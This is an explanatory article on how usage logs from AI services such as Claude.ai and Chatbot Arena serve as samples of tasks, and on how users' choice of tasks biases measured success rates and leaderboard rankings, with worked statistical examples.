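# Real-world usage logs as a sample of tasks given to AI systems

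## What usage logs are and why they are treated as a sample of tasks

A usage log is a record of the requests people made to a deployed AI system and the system's replies. Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants collect these logs as part of their normal operations. Researchers use them to describe what people do with AI and, more controversially, to judge what AI can do. They usually judge capability with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

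Researchers get usage data in three main ways. Public voting sites, the best known being Chatbot Arena, let visitors type a request, show them replies from two unnamed models and record which reply they prefer. Open chat datasets such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M contain real conversations that anyone can read. In company analyses, the firm that runs the service publishes totals and percentages but not the conversations themselves.

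### A success rate and its denominator

Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, reported in *Economic primitives*, the January edition of its Economic Index, that Claude succeeded in about 67% of sampled conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. This is a percentage of sampled conversations, so it does not necessarily mean that Claude can do two-thirds of all tasks.

Anthropic randomly sampled a million conversations from 13 to 20 November 2025, excluding content that its systems had flagged as a possible safety violation. A Claude model, not the user, then judged whether each task had succeeded. The resulting success rate is a share of conversations on one service in one week. Because it counts conversations rather than users, someone who asks for ten recipes in ten conversations counts ten times as much as someone who spends an afternoon on one long program in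 a single conversation. Anthropic says that in its past work, sampling evenly across users gave much the same results. The rate also leaves out tasks that users never mentioned to Claude, which may be most of the tasks they had to do that week.

The measured success rate depends on what is counted. Anthropic found a success rate of 67% for Claude.ai conversations but 49% in the same week for its API, the interface through which customers' own software sends requests to Claude. Neither figure is a success rate for Claude in general. Each API record is one request with one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, while a Claude.ai conversation can include several rounds of correction. Anthropic suggests that this difference may account for the gap. The mix of tasks also differs, with computing and mathematics making up about a third of Claude.ai conversations and nearly half of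 API traffic.

A log entry records the request and the reply. Depending on the source, it may also include a vote, a rating, or follow-up messages in which the user asks for changes or complains. It does not record what happened after the conversation. If Claude drafts a clause for a contract, the log does not show whether a lawyer used it, rewrote it or threw it away. In *New building blocks for understanding AI use*, its short summary of the January results, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it is not always clear how conversations correspond to real-world changes. One example in the full report is a conversation that matches a teacher's task of giving a lecture, but it is not known whether the teacher then lectured any less.

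Logs also omit the rest of the user's work, such as a report she wrote unaided, a phone call she made, or a request she never typed because she thought it was hopeless. Changes in the products have made the logs even less complete. Anthropic (2026) wrote in the June edition of the Economic Index that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because sessions increasingly consist of long tasks that Claude carries out with little supervision. The company added a survey of its users partly to learn what happens outside their sessions.

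### Why researchers turned to logs

Logs are appealing despite these gaps because most benchmarks are not a good sample of real tasks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and treated the items in each as a sample from the much larger set its makers could have used. Few makers chose their items with much care. Some 12.3% of the benchmarks relied entirely on readily available datasets, a further 27.0% did so in part, and only 17.1% used any random selection. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

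Scoring further narrows the choice of tasks. In 81.3% of the benchmarks, at least part of the score came from exact matching, where an answer counts only if it agrees with a stored one. This works for a sum or a multiple-choice question but not for a tactful letter to a landlord. Bean and colleagues also describe a subtler effect of borrowing from existing tests. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that people can handle on paper. A model's score on AIME would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

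Benchmarks also cover fields of work unevenly. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares the US labour market with 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task step by step in a browser or other software. The benchmarks' 72,342 tasks are concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the examples the team analysed and legal work for 0.3%, although the team estimates that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to "methodological convenience", meaning that benchmark authors favour fields where tasks are easy to state and results are easy to check.

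Benchmark questions about a single subject can differ greatly from the questions users ask. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compares climate questions from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and a French question-answering service with ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks. About 60% of the benchmark was fact lookup, roughly 40 percentage points more than among the real requests. Users more often wanted advice or a piece of writing, and they asked about climate policy and the energy transition, which ClimaQA hardly covers. The comparison uses one benchmark in two versions, so the size of the gap may not hold for other subjects, but its direction matches what the broader reviews found.

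Logged requests avoid this problem because they come from people who wanted something done, and nobody worded them so that a program could mark the answer. Like real work, they are often vague, depend on context, and have no stored answer. Logs are still a selected sample, but users chose the tasks rather than researchers. A third of Claude.ai conversations are in computing and mathematics, so the log leans towards the same field as the agent benchmarks, though for reasons unrelated to marking.

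### Populations, frames and samples

Survey statisticians have terms for this problem. The *target population* is the full set of things someone wants to draw a conclusion about. For AI capability, it is a set of tasks, including any that no one has given to an AI. The *sampling frame* is the list or channel from which the sample is drawn, such as a register of addresses or the traffic of one chatbot. A *random sample* is selected from the frame by chance, and each member has a known probability of selection. A *non-random sample* is selected in some other way, often by the members themselves.

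In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) compares random sampling to tasting soup. If the soup is well stirred, one spoonful is enough to judge it, however big the pot. Stirring corresponds to random selection, which many large datasets lack because they consist of answers people volunteered or records an office kept for its own purposes.

It is tempting to think that a big enough ladle makes up for this. A test case came in 2021, when several online surveys asked Americans whether they had had a COVID-19 vaccine and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of the doses actually given. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared the two. All three of the surveys they examined had the same target population, US adults, but each drew on a different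 frame:

| Survey | Sampling frame | Typical size | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Census addresses with a known phone number or email | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | A panel recruited by post, with tablets for members who had no internet | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

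The smallest survey came closest to the official figure, which fell within its margin of error in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey had very narrow margins of error that missed the official figure. Bradley and colleagues calculate that its quarter of a million weekly responses estimated the vaccination rate in April about as accurately as a simple random sample of fewer than ten people would have.

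Size didn't help because a larger sample reduces only the random variation between samples. If vaccinated people are more likely to answer than unvaccinated people, that bias remains at any sample size, and extra responses just narrow the margin of error around a wrong value. Meng estimates that 2.3 million voluntary reports of voting intention would have predicted Donald Trump's share of the 2016 vote about as accurately as 400 answers from a true random sample.

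In the vaccine case, Delphi–Facebook selected people at random, but only from Facebook's active users, and those it invited could decline. Anthropic's million conversations are random in the same limited sense, because they were drawn at random from the conversations users had chosen to have. Adjusting usage logs for known imbalances may not remove the bias either. The Census survey reweighted its answers by race, education and other factors, and in late May it still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points.

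Bradley and colleagues could measure the error because the CDC had counted doses independently. The error in a usage log is harder to measure because there is no independent record of how the AI would have done on the tasks people did not give it.

### Three questions that a log might answer

How much all this matters depends on the question being studied. Researchers might use a log to find out what people use AI for, how well AI does on the tasks they bring, or how well it would do on every task they might bring. Each question has a different target population, so a sample that is excellent for one can be poor for another.

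In a study of what people use AI for, the target population is the requests themselves, and the operator of a service has nearly all the requests made to it. A random draw from its log is therefore a proper random sample of those requests. The sample still covers only one company's customers, and its results depend on when it was taken. In Anthropic's June data, tax questions on 14 April ran at eight times their daily average in May, a surge that a sample from one week in November would miss. The company has since replaced its seven-day samples with continuous ones.

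Measuring how well AI does on the tasks people bring to it involves the same requests, but a person or a model must also decide what counts as success. The 67% is an *observed success rate*, the share of logged tasks judged successful. It describes that week's conversations accurately only if those judgments are accurate.

It is hard to estimate from a usage log how well AI would do on everything people might bring to it, because the target population includes *unattempted tasks*, which users do not give to the AI and for which the log has no results. Suppose an office worker has ten tasks in a week, gives six to Claude and gets four of them done. The observed success rate is 67%. If she had given Claude all ten, the rate could have been anything from 40% to 80%, depending on the other four tasks, and more detail about the six would not narrow that range to a single figure.

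She probably held back those four deliberately. According to Anthropic's January report, the choice depends on the user's judgement about what will work, the effort of setting the problem up for Claude, and the time it would save. If users avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the observed success rate will be higher than the model would achieve across the full range of tasks. In its summary, Anthropic states more directly that users bring tasks they are more confident will work. Selection can also hide progress. When a better model comes out, people may give it harder versions of the same tasks, and Anthropic warns that the measured success rate may not rise.

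To identify unattempted tasks, a researcher needs a list of tasks that does not come from the log. For paid work, researchers usually use O*NET, a free public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It profiles more than 900 occupations and describes the tasks each involves. Its *Task Statements* file has 18,838 entries in release 31.0, each linked to exactly one occupation. A typical entry, for software developers, begins "Modify existing software to correct errors" and goes on to adapting software to new hardware and improving its performance. This was the most common task in Anthropic's November sample, at 6% of Claude.ai conversations. The same profile includes supervising programmers, coordinating the installation of a system and training its users, which people do largely outside a chat window.

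Anthropic found a little over 3,000 distinct work tasks in its Claude.ai sample, about a sixth of the O*NET list. Some of the missing tasks are physical work, but a task's absence doesn't necessarily mean that Claude can't do it. Some tasks may have appeared too rarely for Anthropic to release figures on them, since its privacy rules exclude very small categories. Others may be tasks that Claude could do but nobody thought to give it.

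O*NET is also imprecise because one entry can cover tasks of very different sizes. Anthropic gives the example of debugging, which may mean repairing a small function or reworking an entire codebase. And O*NET covers only paid occupations, while 54% of the Claude.ai conversations were for coursework or personal use.

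## How users' choice of task distorts a measured success rate

An office worker has ten tasks and gives Claude the six she thinks are worth trying. We can use a simple model of how she chooses to work out whether the success rate in her log is higher or lower than Claude's would be on all ten tasks, and how large the difference can be.

For each task x in the target population, let p(x) be the probability that the AI would succeed if given the task, and s(x) the probability that a user submits it. The true success rate is the average of p(x) over every task in the population, while the observed success rate covers only the tasks users submit.

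### Why users submit some tasks and keep others

Whether a user gives a task to an AI depends on how likely she thinks it is to succeed, what the result is worth to her, how much effort the task takes to set up, and what she would do otherwise. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to explain a task to the AI and check the answer, and that she does the job herself if the AI fails. For an hour-long job, trying the AI saves time on average if its chance of success is above 25%, so she will find it worth trying if she thinks the chance is higher than that. For a 20-minute job, the threshold is 75%. She may therefore submit a long report that the AI will probably get wrong, but write a short letter herself even though the AI would have got it right.

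A user is more cautious when she might not notice the AI's mistakes. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) includes this effect in an economic model of when people rely on AI. Using the AI on task x is worth 1 − σ²(x)/q, where σ²(x) is the expected squared error of its answer, and doing without it is worth zero. The number q is the gain from a correct answer over the user's alternative, divided by the loss from error. It is high when little is at stake or answers are easy to check. A user who knew σ²(x) would use the AI whenever σ²(x) was below q.

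A user usually doesn't know how reliable the AI will be on a given task. AI performance is "jagged", meaning it can be excellent on one task and poor on another that looks much the same. As Gans points out, users may then delegate tasks where the AI is unreliable and not delegate tasks where it is reliable.

Whether a user submits a task therefore depends on the success she expects, which may differ from p(x). If neither her expectations nor the other three factors were related to p(x), the log would be a fair sample. Other things equal, the better users are at guessing what the AI can do, the more their log will overstate the AI's success rate. Researchers have tested in experiments how well people make such guesses.

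### The size and direction of the bias

Write E for the average over all tasks in the target population. The chance that a task appears in the log as a success is p(x) times s(x). Users submit a share E[s] of all tasks, and a share E[ps] of all tasks end up as logged successes, so in a large log the observed success rate is E[ps] / E[s]. The covariance of p and s, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is E[ps] − E[p] × E[s]. Dividing it by E[s] gives the bias:

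**observed rate − true rate = Cov(p, s) / E[s]**

Meng uses the same identity for surveys, replacing the probability with a 1 if a person's answer was recorded and a 0 if it wasn't. In that form the identity is exact for any dataset, random or not, provided the recorded answers are right. In a usage log, a model that misjudges whether a conversation succeeded adds a separate error.

When users are more likely to submit tasks that the AI does well, the covariance is positive and the log overstates the true rate. The covariance can also be negative. For example, a programmer who can fix a routine bug faster than she can describe it may turn to the AI only when she is stuck, so her log will consist mostly of hard problems.

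Heavier use does not necessarily reduce the bias. If users submitted twice as many tasks of every kind, the covariance and E[s] would both double, so the bias would stay the same. The bias shrinks only when users submit tasks of different difficulty at more even rates.

### A worked example

Suppose a population of 1,000 tasks contains three kinds. Users often give the AI tasks of kind A, which it does well, occasionally give it tasks of kind B, and never give it tasks of kind C.

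| Kind | Tasks | AI's success rate | Share submitted | Tasks in the log | Successes in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 90% | One half | 200 | 180 |
| B | 300 | 50% | One tenth | 30 | 15 |
| C | 300 | 10% | None | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 54% | 23% | 230 | 195 |

The log contains 195 successes in 230 tasks, a success rate of 85%. If the AI were given all 1,000 tasks, it would succeed at 360 of kind A, 150 of kind B and 30 of kind C, or 54% overall. In the identity, E[ps] is 0.195 and E[p] × E[s] is 0.54 × 0.23, or about 0.124, so the covariance is about 0.071. Dividing the covariance by E[s], which is 0.23, gives a bias of about 31 percentage points, the difference between the two rates.

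Meng also splits this kind of error into three factors: the correlation between an item's value and whether it gets recorded, a term that depends on the share recorded, and how much the values vary. For people who reported a vote for Trump in a 2016 survey, Meng estimated a correlation of only about −0.005, which was enough to make millions of answers about as accurate as a random sample of a few hundred. In the example, the correlation between submission and success is about 0.34, and the 230 logged tasks come about as close to the true rate as a random sample of three tasks typically would.

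Different users could make the same AI look worse than it is. If they submitted one tenth of A and half of both B and C, the log would show 126 successes in 340 tasks, or 37%, which is 17 percentage points below the true rate.

An analyst who knows how common each kind of task is can try to correct the log by reweighting it. Users submit half of A and a tenth of B, so each logged A task counts twice and each logged B task ten times. The weighted log then has 510 successes in 700 tasks, or 73%. This rate is correct for A and B together, but it excludes C, because users submit no C tasks and the weight for one would be one divided by zero.

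Reweighting assumes positivity, meaning that every case has some chance of entering the sample. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this assumption is rarely reasonable when people's own predictions determine which outcomes are recorded. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Data on released defendants would then contain no information about how such people behave on release, and a model trained on those data could only extrapolate. An analyst who applies the 73% to all 1,000 tasks extrapolates to C in the same way, and the result is 19 points too high.

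### How much the log can establish

An analyst can work out every overall rate consistent with the data instead of guessing a value for the missing cases. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, known as partial identification. Molinari's *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) introduces it with an example from Manski's work in 1989. A researcher interviews a random sample of homeless people and wants to know what share have a home six months later, but by then she can find only some of them. The share is lowest if everyone she couldn't find is still homeless, and highest if they all have homes.

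*Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) gives the general rule for bounding the success rate across all tasks, observed or not. The lower bound is the success rate among observed tasks times the share observed, and the upper bound adds the whole unobserved share. In the worked example, the 195 logged successes give a lower bound of 19.5%. If all 770 unsubmitted tasks would also have succeeded, the rate would be 96.5%, which is the upper bound.

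Narrowing that range requires assumptions. If the submitted A and B tasks are typical of their kinds, the AI would succeed at 510 of the 700 tasks in those two kinds. The 300 tasks of kind C could then all fail or all succeed, so the overall rate lies between 51% and 81%. Further assumptions give narrower answers:

| What the analyst assumes | Overall success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the 770 unsubmitted tasks | 19.5% to 96.5% |
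| Submitted A and B tasks are typical of their kinds | 51% to 81% |
| The same, and the AI does no better on C than on B | 51% to 66% |
| The same for A and B, and C goes as well as A and B do on average | 73% |
| Unsubmitted tasks as a whole go as well as submitted ones | 85% |

The two assumptions that produce a single figure are both badly wrong here, because the true rate is 54%. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

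As with the vaccine surveys, collecting more of the same data does not help. Molinari calls this an identification problem, which remains until someone collects a different and better type of data. If the population and the log were both a thousand times larger, the range under the second assumption would still be 51% to 81%. Having the AI attempt a random sample of C tasks would narrow the range.

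A usage log is also a harder case than the homelessness survey, because the survey's researcher knows how many people she failed to find. The log contains 230 tasks and doesn't show that there were 770 others. Even the widest range in the table depends on a count of all 1,000, which has to come from another source, such as a work diary or a job task list like O*NET. Without that count, the true rate could be almost anything.

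### What happens when the model improves

Suppose a new model succeeds at 80% of C tasks instead of 10%, but users still assume C is hopeless. The true rate rises from 54% to 75%. The log still contains 195 successes in 230 tasks, because users submit the same tasks as before.

A log with no C tasks is therefore equally consistent with an AI that nearly always fails at them and one that nearly always succeeds. Assumptions that were sensible for the old model can also become false without any sign of this in the data. An analyst who still assumed that the AI did no better on C than on B would report a range of 51% to 66%, which no longer contains the true rate.

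Users may be slow to discover the improvement, because people who never try C get no evidence that it now works. Gans derives a limit on how fast users can learn which tasks an AI does reliably. Learning is slow when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability varies sharply between similar tasks.

Suppose instead that the new model succeeds at 60% of C tasks and users notice, so they start submitting half of them. The log gains 150 tasks, of which 90 succeed, and the observed success rate falls from 85% to 75% (285 out of 380), even though the true rate has risen from 54% to 69%. An analyst who looked only at the overall observed rate would conclude that the new model was worse.

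The bridge that Gans uses to illustrate jagged performance leads to the same result. The pylons are things the AI knows, and longer spans between them sag more. Spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, so the 8-metre spans make up 80% of the bridge, and the span containing a randomly chosen point is 6.8 metres long on average. A user who can see the pylons and refuses any span longer than 6 metres would have a record of only 2-metre spans. With twice as many pylons, the spans are 1 and 4 metres long and she crosses all of them. The average in her record, measured in the same way, rises from 2 to 3.4 metres, even though every span on the bridge is half as long as before.

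The observed success rate can also rise while the model stays the same. If users in the original example grew tired of failures on B and stopped submitting those tasks, the log would contain 180 successes in 200 tasks, or 90%.

Breaking the log down by type of task would help with some of these cases. When users begin to submit C, the success rates for A and B stay at 90% and 50%, so the analyst can see that the fall in the overall rate comes from new, harder tasks. But this works only if the categories separate easy tasks from hard ones.

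### Selection inside a category

A category such as "fix a bug" covers both small and large repairs, and users choose which bugs to submit just as they choose which kinds of task to submit. Suppose a company has 60 small bugs, of which the AI can fix 90%, and 40 large ones, of which it can fix 30%. The AI would fix 66% of all 100 bugs. If programmers submitted 50 of the small bugs and 10 of the large ones, the log would show 48 successes in 60 attempts, or 80%.

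Giving the category its correct share of all work does not fix this, because every logged bug gets the same weight and the category's rate stays at 80%. In the three-kind example, the same problem would make both the reweighted 73% and the range of 51% to 81% unreliable, since both assume that the submitted A and B tasks are typical.

Statisticians call that assumption *missing at random*. It means that, within a category, the AI would succeed at the same rate on tasks people didn't submit as on tasks they did. Molinari notes that this assumption may fail in practice, but that the available data can never refute it. Refuting it would require results from the tasks people didn't submit.

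The programmer knows things about the bug that the category leaves out, such as how old the code is and whether anyone documented it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the same problem in evaluating algorithms against human decision-makers, who may have seen information that the records omit. It derives ranges for this situation, and obtains single values only by assuming that outcomes are missing at random, given the recorded characteristics, and that cases with outcomes overlap enough with those without.

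Finer categories reduce the problem. With separate figures for small and large bugs, the analyst could recover the 66%. But some small bugs are harder than others, and each finer category contains fewer logged tasks.

### Corrections that use information about the missing cases

Economists faced a similar problem in studying women's wages. A survey records a wage only for women who work, and a woman is more likely to work if the wage she could earn is high compared with the value of her time at home. Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, treats the resulting bias as an omitted-variable problem. A regression on working women leaves out the unmeasured influences that led them to take jobs, and those influences may also affect their pay.

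Heckman's correction has two stages. A researcher first uses data on all women, working or not, to estimate each woman's probability of working from characteristics such as the number of children she has. The researcher then uses this estimate to calculate a correction term, which is larger for women who were unlikely to work, and adds it to the wage regression as an extra variable.

The standard version assumes that the unmeasured influences on working and on wages follow a joint normal distribution, a two-variable form of the bell curve. In practice, it also works best with a factor that affects whether a woman works but not what she could earn. For AI use, a comparable factor might be whether an employer pays for a subscription, as long as this affects how often staff submit a task but not how difficult the task is.

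The first stage is a more basic obstacle because it requires information about people who are missing from the wage data. Econometricians call a sample *censored* if it includes the characteristics of cases whose outcomes are missing, and *truncated* if it leaves those cases out entirely. A usage log is truncated because it has no entry for a task the user never submitted. If someone wrote a letter herself, the log contains no information about what made her less likely to submit it. Applying Heckman's method would require a separate record of people's tasks, including those they did not give to the AI.

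Even with such records, a correction can depend heavily on how the researcher builds it. Mulligan and Rubinstein (2008), in *Selection, investment, and women's relative wages over time*, used Heckman's method on repeated US population surveys. They found that in the 1970s women who worked full-time and year-round tended to have lower earning potential than other women with similar recorded characteristics, and that by the 1990s this had reversed. Much of the apparent narrowing of the gender pay gap would then reflect a change in which women worked. Similarly, a measured AI success rate can change because users bring different tasks.

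Bar, Kim and Leukhina argue that the wage equation behind this result was wrong. After correcting it, they attribute 39% of the narrowing to selection, down from 78%. They also find that working women were already positively selected in the 1970s. Selection contributes to the narrowing in both analyses, but changing one equation halved its estimated share.

Machine learning researchers call a related difficulty the *selective labels problem*. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) illustrate it with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that person, so no one can check an algorithm's predictions about defendants who stayed in jail. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) explains that this makes new AI systems harder to test because the test data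 come from the same human decisions that the AI is supposed to improve.

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a solution called contraction, which uses disagreement between judges. It starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, because their outcomes cover the widest range of people. The algorithm ranks these defendants by risk and "detains" the riskiest until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The researchers can then compare the algorithm's record with the stricter judge's by how many released defendants failed to return to court. The comparison is fair only if the judges received similar cases. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes the approach as relying on nearly random assignment of cases and on differences in judges' release rates.

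A company could do something similar with AI by assigning support requests to its staff at random. If one employee gave nearly all of hers to the AI, the success rate in her log would be close to the AI's success rate on all requests. Users of a public chatbot don't receive their tasks at random, since a teacher and a programmer have different tasks to begin with. If even the employee who used the AI most never gave it tasks of kind C, her log would be no more informative about C than anyone else's.

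De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest a way to handle cases that nobody selects. Their method treats the experts' prediction as the recorded outcome in cases where experts almost always make the same decision. They tested it on the first referral for each of 47,305 children to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The method made no difference to overall performance on the real data, partly because there were few referrals that workers could be confidently predicted to dismiss. The team also built an artificial version of the data in which workers correctly dismissed many more referrals. A model trained only on investigated cases did badly on the dismissed ones, and tests on investigated cases alone did not reveal the problem.

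For the three kinds of task, this method would count every C task as a failure, because users unanimously avoid C. The estimate would be 51%, close to the true 54%. If the new model then learned to do 80% of C tasks, the true rate would rise to 75%, but the estimate would stay at 51%. The method depends on experts being right when they agree, but users who agree that a task is hopeless may have learned that from an older model.

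## Chatbot Arena and other public collections of user prompts

Chatbot Arena, the best known public voting site, picks the two models that answer each prompt and hides their names, so visitors can't keep hard tasks away from models they think are weak. But visitors still choose what to type, so tasks they don't attempt are missing here too.

The research organisation LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena in April 2023. The site later became LMArena and, in early 2026, Arena. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The site suggests no requests, so a visitor types any request she likes. Two models answer side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". She can continue the conversation if she is undecided, then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". She sees which models they were only after voting.

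By mid-2026, Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. That is one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because the site also lets users chat with a single model. It now has separate leaderboards for text, web development, search, documents, images, video and agents. On 1 July 2026, the text leaderboard had about 7.1 million votes on 369 models, according to a snapshot in *Chatbot Arena*, a guide to the site by the vendor Botnation.

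### From votes to ratings

Counting wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons. It gives each AI model a strength, written ξ, and sets the probability that A beats B at:

**P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))**

Two models of equal strength each win half the time. Arena's software computes the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It can compare two models without a direct matchup, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. Chiang and colleagues also weight each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of that pairing, so that pairs the site shows often don't dominate the result.

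Only differences in strength matter, so Arena fixes one model's score and expresses the others relative to it, on a scale like the one used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%. In Botnation's snapshot, the top model had 1509 points and the twelfth had 1478, a lead that means an expected win rate of about 54%. Small effects can therefore change the order of the top models.

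### How the prompt mix changes the ranking

Giving each model a single strength works only if one model's advantage over another is about the same on every kind of prompt. Suppose model X beats model Y on 60% of chat prompts but only 40% of coding prompts. If chat makes up 70% of prompts and coding the rest, X wins 54% of the time overall (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40%). If chat makes up only 30%, X wins 46%. This change in the mix of prompts alone moves X from 28 points ahead of Y to 28 points behind on Arena's scale.

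The gap between two models can vary widely by topic. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations. A site whose users mostly asked for film recommendations would have rated the two models as nearly equal.

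Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. The change matters most for models that the site has retired, because their scores come from an older mix of prompts.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect with four models and two types of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% of the time on the second. Most battles used the first type at the start and the second type later. Withdrawing model D halfway through produced a different final ranking from keeping all four models throughout.

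The operators' decisions can also change the mix of tasks. From March 2026, Arena turned 10% of its single-model chats into battles, and in May it began counting the votes from them. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these votes come from longer and harder requests, with more coding and more detailed instructions. They may be closer to everyday use than the earlier votes, but scores from before and after the change are based on different tasks.

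### Who visits and what they ask

Chatbot Arena's founding paper covers about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users up to January 2024. About 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. Chiang and colleagues grouped the prompts into 600 topics, from poetry to medical questions. The largest topic held only about 1% of the prompts, which they took as a sign of diversity. They expected most of their users to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models, and they warned that requests typed into a chat page might not resemble professional use.

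Prompts can cover a wide range of topics and still leave large gaps. Singh and colleagues cite a count of 33,000 Arena prompts in which dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none were about Chaucer. They add that the many developers who use the site may submit a disproportionate number of puzzles and maths problems, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry".

A later release contains 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that, of the prompts collected through a redesigned version of the site, 37% counted as hard, 26% involved coding, 12% were creative writing and 7% were maths. These categories can overlap. Slightly more than half of the prompts were in English.

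Such shares depend on the model that sorts the prompts. The share labelled "instruction following" fell sharply in 2025, and LMArena traces most of the fall to a change of classifier. In its tests, the old classifier found 89% of the prompts that belonged in this category, but only 57% of the prompts it put there belonged. The new one found 70%, and 89% of the prompts it put there belonged. For every 100 prompts that belonged, the old classifier would therefore have labelled about 156 and the new one about 79, so the category would have shrunk by about half even if visitors' prompts had not changed.

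The operators also remove votes before calculating scores. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a cap on about 1,000 very common prompts, most of them versions of "hello", since first-time visitors often type a greeting. By July 2025, a stricter filter for repeated prompts was discarding around 10% of votes. Another filter drops conversations in which the visitor tries to identify the model. These steps make the ranking more useful but the published prompts a less exact record of what people typed.

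Arena's data doesn't show what its visitors do for a living. In November 2025, Arena introduced eight occupational categories, including law and medicine, but these describe the subject of a prompt. A question about a rash counts as medical whether a doctor or a worried parent typed it. Scale AI, a data company, runs a rival voting site called Showdown. Scale Labs sorted 108,176 of Showdown's battle prompts by profession, using the job titles on users' résumés, which Arena doesn't have.

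### What the setting screens out

Private material is an obvious gap in Chatbot Arena's data. Visitors had to accept terms that let the operators publish their conversations. Arena still shares conversation data, after removing personal details, with the companies whose unreleased models it tests. A lawyer working on a client's confidential contract, for example, has good reason to use another service.

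Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena limited each prompt to 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, which is too short to include a long report or a large piece of software. Most conversations were also short. They averaged 1.3 turns in the founding paper, and only 18% of those in the 2025 release had more than one turn.

Arena has since begun to cover some of this work. In March 2026 it began ranking models on PDF files that users upload, and in June it launched Agent Arena, where models carry out multi-step tasks. These additions don't capture requests that people withhold for privacy, and they can't fill gaps in the earlier data.

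The setting also suits answers that visitors can judge quickly. A visitor can tell at once whether a poem is funny, but checking a tax calculation may take longer than the conversation. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to check the facts in 160 battles and then judge them, which took three to five minutes per battle. Visitors agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to visitors making mistakes or missing factual errors.

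Those mistakes seem to have favoured the weaker model. Visitors preferred GPT-4 Turbo to a small version of Llama 2 in 81% of battles, while the two experts preferred it in 89% and 87%. This check covered only tasks that visitors had chosen to bring, and people have little reason to bring a task that takes a day to verify to a voting site.

### Preference and success

A vote records which answer a visitor preferred, not whether either answer completed the task. If visitors prefer model X to model Y 60% of the time, both models may have succeeded at every task or failed at every task. An Arena score therefore can't substitute for the success rates that Anthropic reports.

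A vote for "both are bad" is the closest thing to a failure in the data. It means that neither answer met the visitor's standard, but visitors' standards change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

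A change in the voters probably explains the rise better than harder prompts do. The rise remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for language, content and seven difficulty tags, and it appeared even on easy English prompts. Voters whom they could follow over time, using an identifier based on network address, also became harsher. However, the data contained no prompt text, so the requests may have become harder in ways the tags miss.

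The models improved a great deal over the same period. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site went from 19.4% to 20.6%, so treating those votes as a failure rate would have led to the wrong conclusion that AI had made no progress.

The relative judgements were more stable. In 2024 the stronger model in a fixed pair won a constant share of the votes that picked a winner. Chen and colleagues could also remove most of the drift by estimating it from other unchanged models judged in the same month. The same method might help with user ratings in company logs if the company keeps an old model running for comparison.

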